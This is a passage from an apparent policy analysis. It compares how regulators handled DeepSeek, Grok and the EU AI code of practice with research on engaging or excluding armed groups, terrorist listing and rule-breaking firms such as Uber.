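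Appointing the representative required little of DeepSeek. It hired a firm that provides the service to many companies, and it did not have to move any data. But the appointment gave European officials somebody to contact, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that European law does not apply. An order like this may be a reasonable first step for a regulator facing a company that denies jurisdiction.

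Berlin's data protection commissioner had less success. On 6 May 2025 she asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores, stop sending data to China, or meet the EU's conditions for such transfers. DeepSeek did none of these. On 27 June she declared the transfers unlawful and notified Apple and Google, expecting "a prompt review of a blocking" (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information, 2025). The law did not oblige either company to remove the app, and both left it in their German stores.

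The legal basis for the request was also open to question. Christakis argues that the EU's rules on data transfers don't apply when a foreign company collects data directly from users, as DeepSeek does, although the company's other duties under EU law still apply. Apple and Google have not said that this was their reason, but a company asked to remove a rival's product has good cause to want a solid legal argument first.

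### Grok in Southeast Asia, Britain and the EU

In late December 2025 xAI made it easier for people on X to edit photographs with Grok, and many used it to create sexualised pictures of real women and, in some cases, children. Indonesia's communications ministry blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and demanded an explanation from X. Malaysia restricted it a day later, and the Philippines followed in mid-January.

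The Malaysian regulator stated its demands most clearly. It sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January asking for technical and moderation safeguards, and objected that X's replies relied mainly on users to report abuse. When it restricted Grok, it said it would restore access once effective safeguards were in place and that it was still willing to talk to the company.

On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and that X would prevent users from generating such pictures where they are illegal. The Philippines moved to restore access on 21 January, after xAI promised to change the tool there. Malaysia did so on 23 January, once its regulator was satisfied that X had added safeguards. Indonesia followed on 1 February, based on a letter from X describing its measures, but reserved the right to block Grok again if it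 found further violations. The blocks lasted from about one to three weeks.

A test is stronger evidence than a promise in a letter. In late January, Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain could still get Grok to produce sexualised pictures of their colleagues, even when they told it that the colleague had not consented. They did not test Grok in Southeast Asia, so their results don't show that X broke its promises there. But the results suggest that governments should test a product themselves before they restore access to it.

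Britain and the EU investigated without blocking access. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in serious cases, ask a court to have a service blocked. Ofcom welcomed the change of 14 January but kept its investigation open. It later explained that it could not examine pictures people made in the separate Grok app, because Britain's online safety law doesn't cover every kind of chatbot. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its internal documents about Grok, and on 26 January it opened an investigation into whether X had assessed the risks before introducing Grok's features. Neither regulator had reached a decision when Indonesia restored access.

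X announced its main change three days after the Malaysian restriction and two days after Ofcom opened its case, while other governments were also threatening action. Nobody outside X knows which of these mattered most, so the change does not show that blocking worked and investigating failed. Blocking and investigating also have different purposes. The three Asian governments wanted the pictures to stop and could accept a promise from X. Ofcom and the Commission have to establish what X did and whether it broke the law, which takes longer but can end in a fine and a precedent for other companies.

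### The EU code and the companies that declined it

The EU is trying to obtain commitments before anything goes wrong through its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign the code get an easier relationship with the AI Office. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, the office concentrates on whether signatories are following the code, and it can count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. The Commission also promised that, until August 2026, it would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

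The Commission suggests that developers that have not signed the code compare their own measures with it, and has warned that they may receive more requests for information and access to their models.

This arrangement put little pressure on Meta in the year after it refused to sign, because the Commission could not yet use its enforcement powers. By not signing, a company that expected to comply in its own way mainly lost the benefit of the doubt from the Commission.

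xAI, which signed only the safety chapter, praised it but complained that other parts of the code would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. Its signature did nothing to prevent the Grok affair six months later. The safety chapter is mainly about the largest dangers, such as help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks and loss of control over a model, and xAI could take those seriously while neglecting sexualised pictures. A regulator that obtains a commitment on one kind of risk shouldn't assume that the developer will be careful about others.

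The information requests of late August 2026 were the first real use of the Commission's new enforcement powers. The AI Office chose recipients based on what they had failed to do, regardless of whether they had signed the code. This gave holdouts a reason to join the office's technical talks or publish their training data summaries, since doing either could avoid a request. A company can be fined solely for ignoring a request or giving misleading answers. The requests are more like the Greek order than the Italian block because each recipient knows what it has to hand over. They are too recent to show whether developers with no European business, in China or elsewhere, will answer.

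### Does it help to state what will end a block?

The table compares the disputes that have a reasonably clear result.

| Case | Main demand | Pressure | Contact | What the developer changed | Time | Left undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | Privacy notices, opt-outs, age checks | Temporary ban, then a list of required changes | Throughout | Made changes that the authority accepted | About 4 weeks | Past breaches, fined later |
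| DeepSeek, Italy, data protection | Compliance with data protection law | Open-ended block; fines and criminal penalties | One exchange of letters before the order | New European privacy policy; EU representative (after the Greek order) | Block still in force after 12 months | Storage in China; website still reachable |
| DeepSeek, Italy, consumer law | Warnings about false output | Possible finding of unfair practice | Written offers and a hearing | Italian warnings and terms | 8½ months to settle | No proof of fewer errors required |
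| DeepSeek, South Korea | Compliance with privacy law | Agreed suspension of downloads | Throughout | Korean policy, opt-out, end to transfers to Volcano | 72 days | Deletion of old prompts not verified |
| DeepSeek, Greece | An EU representative | Formal order | Brief | Appointed one | 1 week | Everything else |
| DeepSeek, Berlin | Leave the app stores, stop the transfers or make them lawful | Notices to Apple and Google | Request refused | Nothing that met the request | No result | All of it |
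| Grok, Southeast Asia | Safeguards against sexualised pictures | Temporary blocks | Throughout | Limits on editing pictures of real people | 1 to 3 weeks | Independent proof that the limits work |

Developers made concessions during every temporary block that regulators would lift only if the product changed. Italy has obtained less from its open-ended block of DeepSeek, which has lasted much longer. This fits the idea that developers are more willing to change a product when they know the changes will get it back into the market.

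But the Greek authority and AGCM also got what they asked for, without blocking anything. They had told DeepSeek what the complaint was, and the company could see how to end the case. Clear terms may therefore matter more than a block. A block adds urgency, which could be why Korea's case took 72 days and AGCM's took more than eight months, although AGCM's procedure also has more formal stages.

The Berlin commissioner gave DeepSeek clear terms, but they weren't enough to make it comply. All three of its options were burdensome: give up German downloads, build a service outside China, or somehow guarantee protection from Chinese authorities, which it does not control. Once Apple and Google had declined to act, DeepSeek also faced no visible consequences for refusing.

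Korea did not get DeepSeek to keep data out of China either. The company's revised Korean policy disclosed transfers to three organisations in China and one in the United States, and told users they could refuse. The two results differ partly because the Korean commission accepted disclosure and choice, while Berlin wanted the transfers to stop or meet a demanding legal standard.

### How far the pattern can be trusted

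The seven cases in the table are weaker evidence than seven separate cases would be, because they involve only three developers, and five of them involve DeepSeek. The disputes also influenced each other. Once DeepSeek had written a proper privacy policy for one regulator, it could adapt it for the next with little extra work, and X addressed its announcement of 14 January to every government at once.

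Most of the demands were modest too. The competition authority got similar warnings added by the French company Mistral and by Nova AI, a Turkish service that gives access to several chatbots, though neither had been defying regulators. A developer's agreement to display a warning doesn't show that it would also agree to delay a model or limit the model's capabilities.

None of the agreements with DeepSeek dealt with the risk that its models will help someone do serious harm. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's models with 17 well-known techniques for getting around safeguards, and the models complied with 94% to 100% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 5% to 12% for American models. Christakis, who reports these results, notes that the testers ran downloaded copies. DeepSeek agreed to banners and privacy settings for its own chatbot, and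 these don't affect copies that other people run. No government has yet used a temporary block to obtain stronger safeguards in a model's published weights.

These developers might have made the changes anyway because they wanted the market, which is the most serious reason to doubt the regulators' influence. X already had users in all three Asian countries, and OpenAI had good reason to return to Italy in 2023. In that case, the governments mostly affected how soon the changes came.

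DeepSeek's conduct in Italy is harder to explain this way. In January 2025 it claimed that it had no plans to enter the Italian market and withdrew its app from the app stores there. By December it had agreed to produce an Italian version of its terms, which it had not done for any other country. It may have decided that it wanted Italian users, or that adding a few banners would cost less than a fine. Either way, a company's initial claim that it doesn't care about a market is a poor guide to what it will do there later.

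A temporary block gives regulators little leverage over a developer that can do without the market. Christakis and Raj report that DeepSeek's worldwide downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after it released R1, while European regulators were most active. They cite Microsoft's estimates that DeepSeek had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus and 43% in Russia. Its share in the West stayed low, so Western regulators may have protected their own residents, but they did not stop DeepSeek from growing elsewhere. A company in that position would provide a translation and some notices to regain access to Italy or Germany, but perhaps not much more.

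## What does the record with armed groups show?

The disputes with DeepSeek and X involve only a few firms, whereas researchers have compared hundreds of armed groups, including some that governments blacklisted and some that they negotiated with.

### Stedman's theory of spoilers

*Spoiler Problems in Peace Processes* (Stedman, 1997) defines spoilers as any leaders or parties who fight a negotiated peace because they think it threatens their power, worldview and interests. They include parties that sign an agreement and then fail to carry it out, as well as those that attack it from outside.

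Stedman sorts spoilers by what they want. A *limited* spoiler has a specific aim, such as a share of power or safety for its followers, though it may refuse to compromise on that aim. A *total* spoiler wants all the power and won't change its mind, so any concession it makes is a tactic. A *greedy* spoiler demands more when it expects to lose or risk little by doing so, and settles for less when the likely losses or risks grow.

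Each type calls for a different response. With a limited spoiler, mediators can use what Stedman calls *inducement*, offering the group what it asks for if the other parties can accept that. A greedy spoiler needs *socialisation*, in which mediators set standards of conduct, then reward and punish the group until it keeps to them. Inducement alone would teach it to demand more. Only *coercion* works against a total spoiler. This can mean force or a "departing train", in which the peace process goes ahead without the spoiler.

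Stedman tested the theory on peace processes of the early 1990s. In Mozambique, the rebel movement Renamo signed an agreement in 1992 and then stalled over disarmament. The United Nations set up a fund to help Renamo become a political party. Renamo's leader, Afonso Dhlakama, announced a boycott on the eve of the 1994 election, but foreign governments quickly talked him out of it, and he accepted the result when he lost.

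The UN also tried to accommodate Jonas Savimbi, leader of the Angolan rebel movement UNITA, with only a few hundred observers in the country. Savimbi came second in the September 1992 presidential election, called it fraudulent and went back to war. Some 300,000 people died over the next two years. According to Stedman, diplomats kept treating Savimbi as a man with grievances even though he wanted to rule the country.

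Cambodia had two spoilers. The Khmer Rouge refused to disarm, so the UN held the 1993 election without it, and about 90% of registered voters took part. The existing government, led by Hun Sen, then lost the election and threatened to break up the country. It got a share of power in return for staying in the process. Hun Sen seized full control by force in July 1997, the same year Stedman's article appeared.

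The Rwandan agreement of 1993 excluded the CDR, an extremist Hutu party, from the transitional government. The UN sent about 2,500 peacekeepers and threatened to withdraw them if politicians kept delaying the government's formation. Extremists who wanted the peacekeepers gone had no reason to fear this threat. They began the genocide in April 1994, and the UN then withdrew most of its force. Stedman put the number of dead at over a million in his 1997 text and at over 800,000 in a later version, published in the National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000).

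### Does a group's character matter, or its opportunities?

Stedman's advice requires officials to know a group's type before they choose a strategy, but a group's conduct often reveals its type only after the strategy has failed. Kelly Greenhill and Solomon Major raised a deeper objection in *The Perils of Profiling* (2007). They argued that a group's demands depend mostly on what it could win by fighting, so a group that looks like a greedy or total spoiler may just be responding to a chance to gain more by fighting.

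They re-examined some of Stedman's own cases, including Angola and Mozambique. In Angola, Savimbi could pay for a new war with diamonds, and there were hardly any peacekeepers to stop him. In Mozambique, Renamo had lost its South African backing, had no comparable source of money and faced thousands of UN troops. On this reading, Renamo's leader, Dhlakama, might have behaved like Savimbi in Savimbi's position. Ogutcu Fu adds that the major and regional powers that had intervened in Mozambique broadly supported its 1992 agreement.

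The two theories imply different policies. A government that follows Stedman would study what the group's leader has said in private, what he has refused, and whether his followers share his aims. A government that follows Greenhill and Major would watch the group's money, weapons and foreign support. It would try to reduce these before signing anything and hold back some of the rewards until the group had disarmed. It would also avoid any deal that gave a strong group much less than it could take by force, unless outside powers were ready to make up the difference.

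E-International Relations' *Reconciling Actor-Based and Context-Based Theories* argues that governments can combine the two sets of strategies. That seems right for greedy spoilers, because Stedman also thinks their demands rise and fall with their opportunities. But the theories conflict over total spoilers. Stedman thinks bargaining with one is dangerous, while Greenhill and Major think that even a fanatical leader may keep an agreement when he is weak. The case of the Khmer Rouge can't show which view is right, because the group had both extreme aims and dwindling support from China.

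Findley (2007), in *Spoiling the Peace or Seeking the Spoils?*, argues that spoilers can be understood only by following them through all three stages of a peace process. Unlike Stedman, he also counts nonviolent obstruction as spoiling.

### Leaving some parties out

David Cunningham's *Veto Players and Civil War Duration* (2006) used data on civil wars since the Second World War and found that those with more veto players lasted longer. A *veto player* is a group strong enough to keep the war going even if everyone else stops. Cunningham argues that each additional one narrows the range of deals that all can accept and makes it harder to judge who would win if the fighting continued. Each also has a reason to sign last, when its signature is worth most. This gives mediators a reason to worry about how many armed groups they invite to talks.

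A peace settlement can hold among the groups that sign it even if others don't. Desirée Nilsson's *Partial Peace* (2008) examined settlements from 1989 to 2004, recording whether each rebel group had signed and whether it kept fighting the government. Groups left out often kept fighting, but those that had signed were no more likely to return to war than signatories of settlements that included everyone. Nilsson argues that the signatories knew who was missing and had already taken the expected violence into account.

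However, mediators are probably more willing to leave out a group that looks too weak to wreck the settlement, which would make partial deals look safer than they are. Together, the two studies suggest that a group's ability to continue the war alone is a better reason to invite it than the fact that it is armed.

### What listing does to peace talks

When a government lists a group as terrorist, talks with it become more awkward. They can also become legally risky for private mediators, as *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* showed. *Proscribing peace* (Haspeslagh, 2023) found that listing the FARC, Colombia's largest rebel group, made negotiations with it harder and longer.

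In her thesis, *The effect of proscription on pre-negotiation* (2018), Haspeslagh compared how the two sides reached the table before the Caguán talks of 1999–2002 and before the Havana talks of 2012–2016. She interviewed more than 50 people involved and analysed 20 years of public statements by both sides. Part of the damage was practical. According to a notice from PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, the book found that listing greatly reduced the number of outsiders who could mediate. Haspeslagh had reached a similar conclusion in *Listing terrorists* (2013), after workshops with mediators, diplomats and counterterrorism officials.

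The other part was political, because a president who has called his opponents terrorists for years can't easily explain why he is meeting them. Haspeslagh's remedy is a "linguistic ceasefire". The University of St Andrews' *The linguistic ceasefire or how to re-engage listed armed groups* describes its three steps. The government acknowledges that there is a conflict, stops using the word "terrorist", and separates the group from its acts, so that the government can condemn a bombing and still talk to the bombers' leaders. It can take all three steps while the group is still on the list.

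Colombia's government took the first step in 2011, when President Juan Manuel Santos recognised that the country was in an armed conflict, which his predecessor had denied. Clandestine contacts near the Venezuelan border began that spring. Secret talks in Havana followed in February 2012 and public ones in October, according to the International Peace Institute's *Made in Havana* (2017). The institute credits much of the success to a short agenda, after earlier talks had tried to cover far too much.

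These findings come from one country, and the FARC's legal status wasn't the only thing that changed between the two sets of talks. The Colombian army had also badly weakened the group by 2012. The United States had listed the FARC in 1997, before the Caguán talks, so the two cases don't cleanly compare an unlisted group with a listed one. The Havana talks also succeeded while the group was still on the American and European lists. Haspeslagh provides good evidence of how listing gets in the way of talks, but two negotiations can't show how many months it added.

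The United States also kept the FARC on its terrorist list after the war ended. The European Union suspended its own listing in September 2016 to help the peace process and ended it in November 2017 (Daily Sabah 2017). The American government notified Congress of its plans to lift the listing only in November 2021, five years after the final accord (MercoPress 2021). USIP, a peace institute funded by Congress, writes that American officials stayed away from many meetings on the accord during those years to avoid people they had designated. *An outdated interpretation of counter terror law has painted U.S. Colombia programming* describes former FARC members who had turned to clearing landmines. When they arrived for a planning meeting at a Bogotá hotel, an official barred them from entering because the State Department had paid for part of it.

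When the United States delisted the FARC, it listed several breakaway groups that had rejected or abandoned the peace accord. This rewarded the fighters who had disarmed and kept pressure on those who hadn't. Four years later, it treated the EGC, now Colombia's largest criminal army, differently. On 5 December 2025 the group signed an accord with the government that was meant to lead to its disarmament, with Norway, Qatar, Switzerland and Spain as facilitators (Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Norway Facilitates Peace Talks in Colombia*, 2025). The United States listed the group later that month. Analysts quoted in The Bogotá Post's *Washington designated Colombia's EGC a terrorist organization* warned that EGC negotiators would struggle to travel safely and that Colombia could no longer credibly promise not to extradite them.

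### What listing does to violence

Officials list armed groups to cut off their money and reduce attacks, and there is some evidence that listing does so. In *Foreign Terrorist Organization Designation, International Cooperation, and Terrorism*, Phillips (2018) studied 390 groups between 1970 and 2006, of which about 40 were on the American list at some point after its creation in 1997. He measured the yearly change in each group's number of attacks and compared each group before and after listing, controlling for its age, its attacks in the previous year, the loss of its leaders, and the wealth, population and level of democracy of its country.

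Across all countries, listing was associated with about seven fewer attacks than the year before. Groups based in formal military allies of the United States made about 16 fewer attacks, while groups elsewhere showed no significant change. Phillips attributes the difference to cooperation. The United States can freeze accounts in New York by itself, but it needs local police to make arrests and local banks to report transfers. Turkey and the Philippines provided that help, but Indonesia did not ban Jemaah Islamiyah until 2008, six years after the United States listed it.

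The direction of Phillips's result is more consistent than its size. The reduction in allied countries was about 12 attacks when he used only the years since the list began, and about three when he did not compare each group with itself. He found similar patterns when he counted deaths. He also found them when he counted all attacks in the group's country, which makes it less likely that listed groups merely stopped claiming responsibility.

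Phillips and Haspeslagh measure different things, so their findings are compatible. A listing could reduce a group's attacks this year and also delay the settlement that would have ended them. Nobody has measured both effects for the same groups, so governments don't know which is larger.

### Why listed groups differ from the rest

Researchers cannot measure the effect of listing simply by comparing listed groups with unlisted ones, because governments do not choose which groups to list at random. *The Determinants of Terrorist Listing* examined the lists of 35 countries and found that governments are more likely to list groups that attack their domestic interests, and also groups that their allies have listed, even when those groups pose no direct threat to them. The American list is the most influential, according to ICCT, a counterterrorism research centre in The Hague, so an American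 listing may lead other governments to list the same group. Some of the effect attributed to the American listing may therefore come from the other listings.

Politics matters as much as violence in decisions to list armed groups as terrorist organizations. According to Sonnemans (2017), Colombia failed to persuade the EU to list the FARC in 2002, then pressed hard for a listing later that year after an attack on a crowded church killed 119 civilians. The first Trump administration listed Yemen's Houthis on 19 January 2021, its last full day in office, and the Biden administration removed them the next month (Phillips and El Masri, *How Do Governments Decide Which Groups Are “Terrorist Organizations”?*, 2022), although the group had hardly changed.

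This makes the estimates harder to interpret in at least two ways. First, governments may list a group just after a surge of attacks, and surges tend to subside by themselves, so listing would appear to cause a decline that would have happened anyway. Phillips partly addresses this problem. He controls for the previous year's attacks, and the State Department listed 28 groups at once in 1997, when they can't all have just had a surge.

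A second, harder problem is that governments sometimes keep a group off the list because they hope to negotiate with it. Best points out in *Why the “Terrorist” Label Helps Some Groups and Hurts Others* that the United States never put the Taliban on its list of foreign terrorist organisations, and Phillips attributes this to the prospect of talks. So the unlisted groups include some that governments already thought they could negotiate with. Listing will look less effective than it is if those groups become less violent because of talks, and more effective if they fight harder to improve their position beforehand.

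Allied governments also tend to take several measures at once. A listing may coincide with American intelligence, training and weapons, so it is hard to say which of them reduced the attacks. Phillips's result held when he controlled for American military aid, but no public dataset records shared intelligence.

### Contact by humanitarian organisations

Some organisations talk to armed groups whether or not those groups are listed. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does so to reach civilians, visit prisoners and explain the laws of war. In its survey for 2024, the ICRC counted more than 450 armed groups of humanitarian concern and estimated that some 210 million people lived in areas those groups controlled or contested. It had contact with most of the groups. Danger to its staff and obstacles created by states were among the reasons it had no contact with the others.

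The survey shows that contact with armed groups is normal, even with very violent ones. It can't show that contact makes them behave better, because it only counts conversations, and groups willing to meet the ICRC may already care more about their reputation. The ICRC also keeps most of what it hears confidential, which helps it gain access but leaves outsiders with little to check.

Geneva Call, a Swiss organisation founded in 2000, asks armed groups for something more definite. They can't join treaties, so it offers them a "deed of commitment" to sign. The first deed bans anti-personnel mines, and later ones cover subjects such as children, sexual violence and health care. About 50 groups have signed the mine ban, promising to report on their conduct and let Geneva Call visit to verify it. The organisation says that most have kept to the ban and signatories have destroyed thousands of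 stockpiled mines.

Those claims rest largely on the groups' own reports and on visits they agreed to, and even a specific accusation can be hard to resolve. The Kurdistan Workers' Party, a listed group, signed the mine ban in 2006. Three years later a mine killed Turkish soldiers near Çukurca and the army blamed the party, but prosecutors later charged a Turkish general over it. A promise not to recruit children is much harder to verify than a mine ban, because inspectors can find and count mines.

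Kristian Gleditsch, Simon Hug and colleagues examined the mine deeds in *International Conventions and Nonstate Actors* (2018), using a model in which the rebels and the government each consider what the other will do. Their evidence supports the idea that the two sides' commitments depend on each other. This makes it hard to credit a signature alone for any change, but it also suggests that a mediator who wants rebels to give up mines should talk to their government about giving them up too.

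### Hayat Tahrir al-Sham in Syria

Hayat Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) grew out of the Nusra Front, al-Qaeda's branch in Syria, which the United States had listed as a terrorist organization. Nusra's leader, now known as Ahmed al-Sharaa, broke with al-Qaeda in 2016 and formed HTS with several other factions the next year. The United States was unconvinced by the break. It offered $10 million for information about him in 2017 and added HTS to the Nusra listing in 2018. By then HTS dominated the north-western province of Idlib, where millions of people, many of them displaced, depended on aid from across the Turkish border.

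Turkey also listed HTS, in August 2018, but it already had soldiers in Idlib and dealt with the group about the soldiers' movements. James Jeffrey, the US envoy for Syria from 2018 to 2020, later told the PBS programme *Frontline* that he had received messages from HTS through intermediaries and thought the group was the least bad option in Idlib. Researchers and journalists visited openly. Robert Ford, a former American ambassador, has said that a British conflict-resolution organisation brought him in from 2023 to help move al-Sharaa into ordinary politics, though Syrian officials described the meetings as routine visits by researchers.

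HTS launched an offensive in late November 2024 and took Damascus on 8 December. Within a week, the American secretary of state said publicly that his government had been in direct contact with the group. On 20 December American diplomats met al-Sharaa in Damascus and told him the United States had dropped the reward. In March 2025 they gave his foreign minister a list of conditions for easing sanctions, which included destroying any remaining chemical weapons, cooperating against terrorism and keeping foreign fighters out of senior posts. President Trump announced in May that he would lift sanctions on Syria, and met al-Sharaa the next day. The State Department took HTS off its list of foreign terrorist organisations on 8 July, citing the group's announced dissolution and the new government's promise to fight terrorism.

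The channels had little to do with bringing HTS to power. It won because it had built a disciplined army while the government's was falling apart, and because Russia and Hezbollah, which had rescued the government before, were busy or weakened. Outside contact can't explain the group's break with al-Qaeda either, because the break came before the contact. Jérôme Drevon and Patrick Haenni, who interviewed the group's leaders in Idlib, argued in *How Global Jihad Relocalises and Where It Leads* (2021) that HTS changed mainly in response to local pressures, such as the need to govern and to keep Turkey's protection. The listing may also have contributed, since al-Sharaa wanted it removed, but nobody can separate its effect from those of the other causes.

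Because of the contacts, officials who had to decide in a few days whether to deal with Syria's new rulers could draw on years of messages, visits and Turkish experience. American officials also told reporters that intelligence they passed to Damascus through the direct channel had helped it stop an Islamic State plot against a Shia shrine in January 2025.

Contact did not prevent atrocities. In March 2025, forces aligned with the new government took part in massacres on the coast that killed about 1,400 people, mostly civilians from the Alawite minority. The United States removed HTS from the list four months later. By then it had also relaxed its demand that foreign fighters be kept out of the Syrian security forces. In June it accepted a plan to bring about 3,500 of them into the army, reasoning that they might otherwise join the Islamic State.

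## How do AI firms differ from armed and political groups?

Ahmed al-Sharaa needed foreign governments to accept him as Syria's ruler and lift their sanctions, whereas DeepSeek is already a company under Chinese law and doesn't need foreign governments to accept it as one. Differences like this determine which findings about armed groups also apply to AI developers. Some of these differences also distinguish companies from political groups, meaning movements that reject a government's authority without taking up arms. No published study seems to have tested these differences on AI developers, so any judgement about what they imply for engaging or excluding developers is an inference.

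### What a company has that an armed group lacks

A company is a legal entity, so a court can serve it with papers, fine it and seize its money, and somebody has the authority to sign an agreement that a court will enforce. Italy's competition authority can fine DeepSeek if it breaks the promises in its settlement, but no court could have fined UNITA for going back to war. This difference favours contact with AI firms, because officials can rely on an enforceable promise more than on a rebel leader's word. The advantage is much smaller when the company keeps all its assets in a country whose courts won't collect the fine.

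Companies also mostly want money, while many armed groups fight for something they won't trade, such as a homeland or a religious state. A regulator can therefore make breaking a rule less profitable and expect a company to respond, which is a reason to engage with companies on conditions. But a company motivated by money will also pay a fine and carry on if it gains more by breaking the rule. The difference is one of degree. The Angolan rebel leader Jonas Savimbi made money from diamonds, and Anthropic risked its Pentagon contract over two restrictions it cared about.

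Armed groups seldom succeed in court. One exception is the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group. In 2010 it persuaded American judges that the State Department had to let it answer the unclassified evidence against it, and the department took it off the terrorist list two years later. Anthropic, WuXi AppTec and Hesai each won at least part of what they asked for, so a government with weak evidence takes a bigger risk when it excludes a company than when it lists an armed group.

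Courts also make it safer for a company to settle, which is another reason to favour contact. Barbara Walter argued in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement* (1997) that rebels often refuse to disarm because, once they have, nobody can make the government keep its side of the bargain. A company that changes its product can still sue if the regulator breaks the deal.

Investors, staff and customers can put pressure on a company. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google decided not to renew it. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just fired, and he returned within days. A fighter who threatens to leave an armed group may be risking his life. Officials can use this pressure by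 explaining their concerns to a developer's investors and large customers as well as its managers, which is a reason to stay in contact. But staff and customers can also side with the company, as some did after the Pentagon designated Anthropic, so officials who exclude a firm harshly may lose their allies inside it.

Companies can also move. Manus moved from China to Singapore, and the founder of the messaging service Telegram left Russia in 2014 and eventually settled in Dubai. An armed group can shelter its leaders abroad but can't easily take its territory or supporters with it. A government that drives a developer out loses the staff and offices through which it could have regulated the company, so it has a reason to talk before the developer leaves. This reason is weaker than companies often suggest, because their customers stay where they are, and the EU AI Act applies to foreign providers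 that sell in the EU.

AI companies don't govern people, as some armed groups do. The Red Cross talks to armed groups partly to reach the people living under them, and aid agencies could hardly have worked in Idlib without dealing with HTS. If a government blocks a chatbot, no one loses access to food or medical care. Businesses that built on the model may lose money, but they can usually switch to another one. One of the best arguments for talking to armed groups therefore doesn't apply to AI companies, which favours exclusion.

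Once a developer has published a model's weights, other people can keep sharing them even if the developer withdraws the model or closes. In August 2024 the American company Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from its page on Hugging Face, but people who had copies posted them again. Excluding a developer does little about weights it has already published, and may end any chance of influencing the next ones. This is a reason to engage with developers that publish weights, provided that contact starts before a release.

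Armed groups often want recognition as much as any practical concession, and governments hesitate to meet them for fear of granting it. The 1949 Geneva Conventions address this fear by stating that applying their minimum rules for civil wars does not change the legal status of the parties. A registered company gains no legal status from a letter or a meeting, so officials can talk to it with much less political risk, which favours contact. Officials can still lend a company prestige, for example by inviting it to a summit or announcing a partnership, and a developer that is breaking the law could use that prestige to reassure customers. Officials can avoid most of this problem by keeping to working meetings.

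### What they have in common

Stedman's advice depended on knowing whether a spoiler's aims were limited or total, and regulators are similarly unsure what developers want. DeepSeek's answer to Italy could have been defiance or the reply of a small, overstretched company. Companies' aims are somewhat easier to judge than rebels' because officials can look at companies' prices, job advertisements and, if they are listed, accounts.

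A developer can also have the support of a state, as Renamo did until it lost South Africa's. But China and the United States show little sign of withdrawing support from the AI companies that serve their interests, so officials in other countries may make more progress in some disputes by talking to the government that supports the company.

AI companies split, as armed groups do. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, left in 2024 and co-founded another rival, Safe Superintelligence. OpenAI's voluntary promises don't bind either company, just as the FARC's signature didn't bind the fighters who rejected the peace accord. But a new AI company needs investors and a large number of chips, so regulators are likely to hear of it early.

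Engaging with either kind of actor may also lead others to conclude that defiance is rewarded. A rebel group may conclude this when it sees a rival given ministries. Companies that signed the EU code can see how the AI Office treats those that refused, and they could conclude the same if the refusers get private talks and a lighter version of the rules.

### Small projects with a cause

Some small AI projects resemble political movements more than Google. In May 2023 the programmer Eric Hartford published instructions for training language models without the examples that teach them to refuse requests. He argued that every interest group deserves its own model and that software on his own computer should do what he wants. A regulator can't put much commercial pressure on someone who gives his models away, and a ban might only confirm his beliefs. But he published under his own name, so officials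 could at least contact him. That August he also accepted a grant from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so even a project like this can have a backer.

Governments have dealt with a similar project outside AI. In May 2013, Cody Wilson, then a law student in Texas, published the files for a printable plastic pistol. Within days the State Department told him to take them down, but people had already downloaded them about 100,000 times. He complied, then sued on free-speech grounds in 2015. A 2018 settlement let him publish again, until several states persuaded a federal judge to block it. The order brought Wilson much publicity and did not recover the files people had downloaded.

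The record with armed groups applies more to people like Wilson and Hartford than to a large company. They won't give up their cause for money, other people can carry on their work, and official hostility may bring them supporters. Officials are unlikely to talk them out of publishing, but might persuade them to make a narrow change that doesn't conflict with their cause, such as leaving out material on biological weapons. Unlike most rebels, they can go to court, and they commit no violence that would justify treating them as a security threat.

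### Companies that grew by breaking the rules

Large AI developers resemble companies that defied regulators in other industries more closely than they resemble armed or political groups. *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) describes companies for which changing the law is a significant part of the business plan. Such a company enters a market without asking permission, relying on a legal grey area or breaking the law. It grows as fast as it can, often at a loss, so that it is "too big to ban" by the time regulators react. When they do, it asks its users to complain to politicians.

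Pollman and Barry's main example is Uber, the ride-hailing company, which reportedly ignored an order to stop from transit regulators in San Francisco, its first city. In Virginia, after the motor vehicle department ordered it to cease operating, Uber sent its users the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds of them wrote within a few days. It also hired lobbyists, and within 48 hours the state's transport secretary told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone. In 2015, when Mayor Bill de Blasio wanted to limit Uber's growth in New York, the company added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed users a 25-minute wait. City hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days. Pollman and Barry write that the city dropped the plan, although it imposed a cap in 2018.

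They add that such a company doesn't need a new law if it can count on regulators not to enforce the old one. Uber often could, and *Uber Über Regulation?* found that regulators rarely enforced the law harshly even where ride-hailing companies were operating illegally.

Wen, Walker and Yue, in *By the People and for the People*, studied American ride-hailing from 2012 to 2019 and found that companies' campaigns among their users were associated with both a higher chance of legalisation and stricter rules. Collier, Dubal and Carter, in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, write that Uber first disregarded the existing rules and politicians then wrote separate ones for it. They think political elites influenced the result more than riders did.

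Some of this lawbreaking may be useful. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) argues that it can give lawmakers democratic feedback on rules that have stopped making sense. This argument is easier to accept for taxi licences, where a failed experiment means some passengers have bad rides, than for safeguards against biological weapons.

AI developers can grow faster than Uber did, because a new user only has to open a website. But it is less clear that users would fight to keep a chatbot when a rival offers much the same thing. When the US government hinted at a ban on Chinese models in July 2026, resistance came mainly from other companies.

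Uber was more willing to comply when the police could detain its managers. According to Pollman and Barry, it refused to shut UberPop in Paris after a new law made the service illegal, and it paid drivers' fines. It suspended the service in July 2015, days after French police detained two of its executives.

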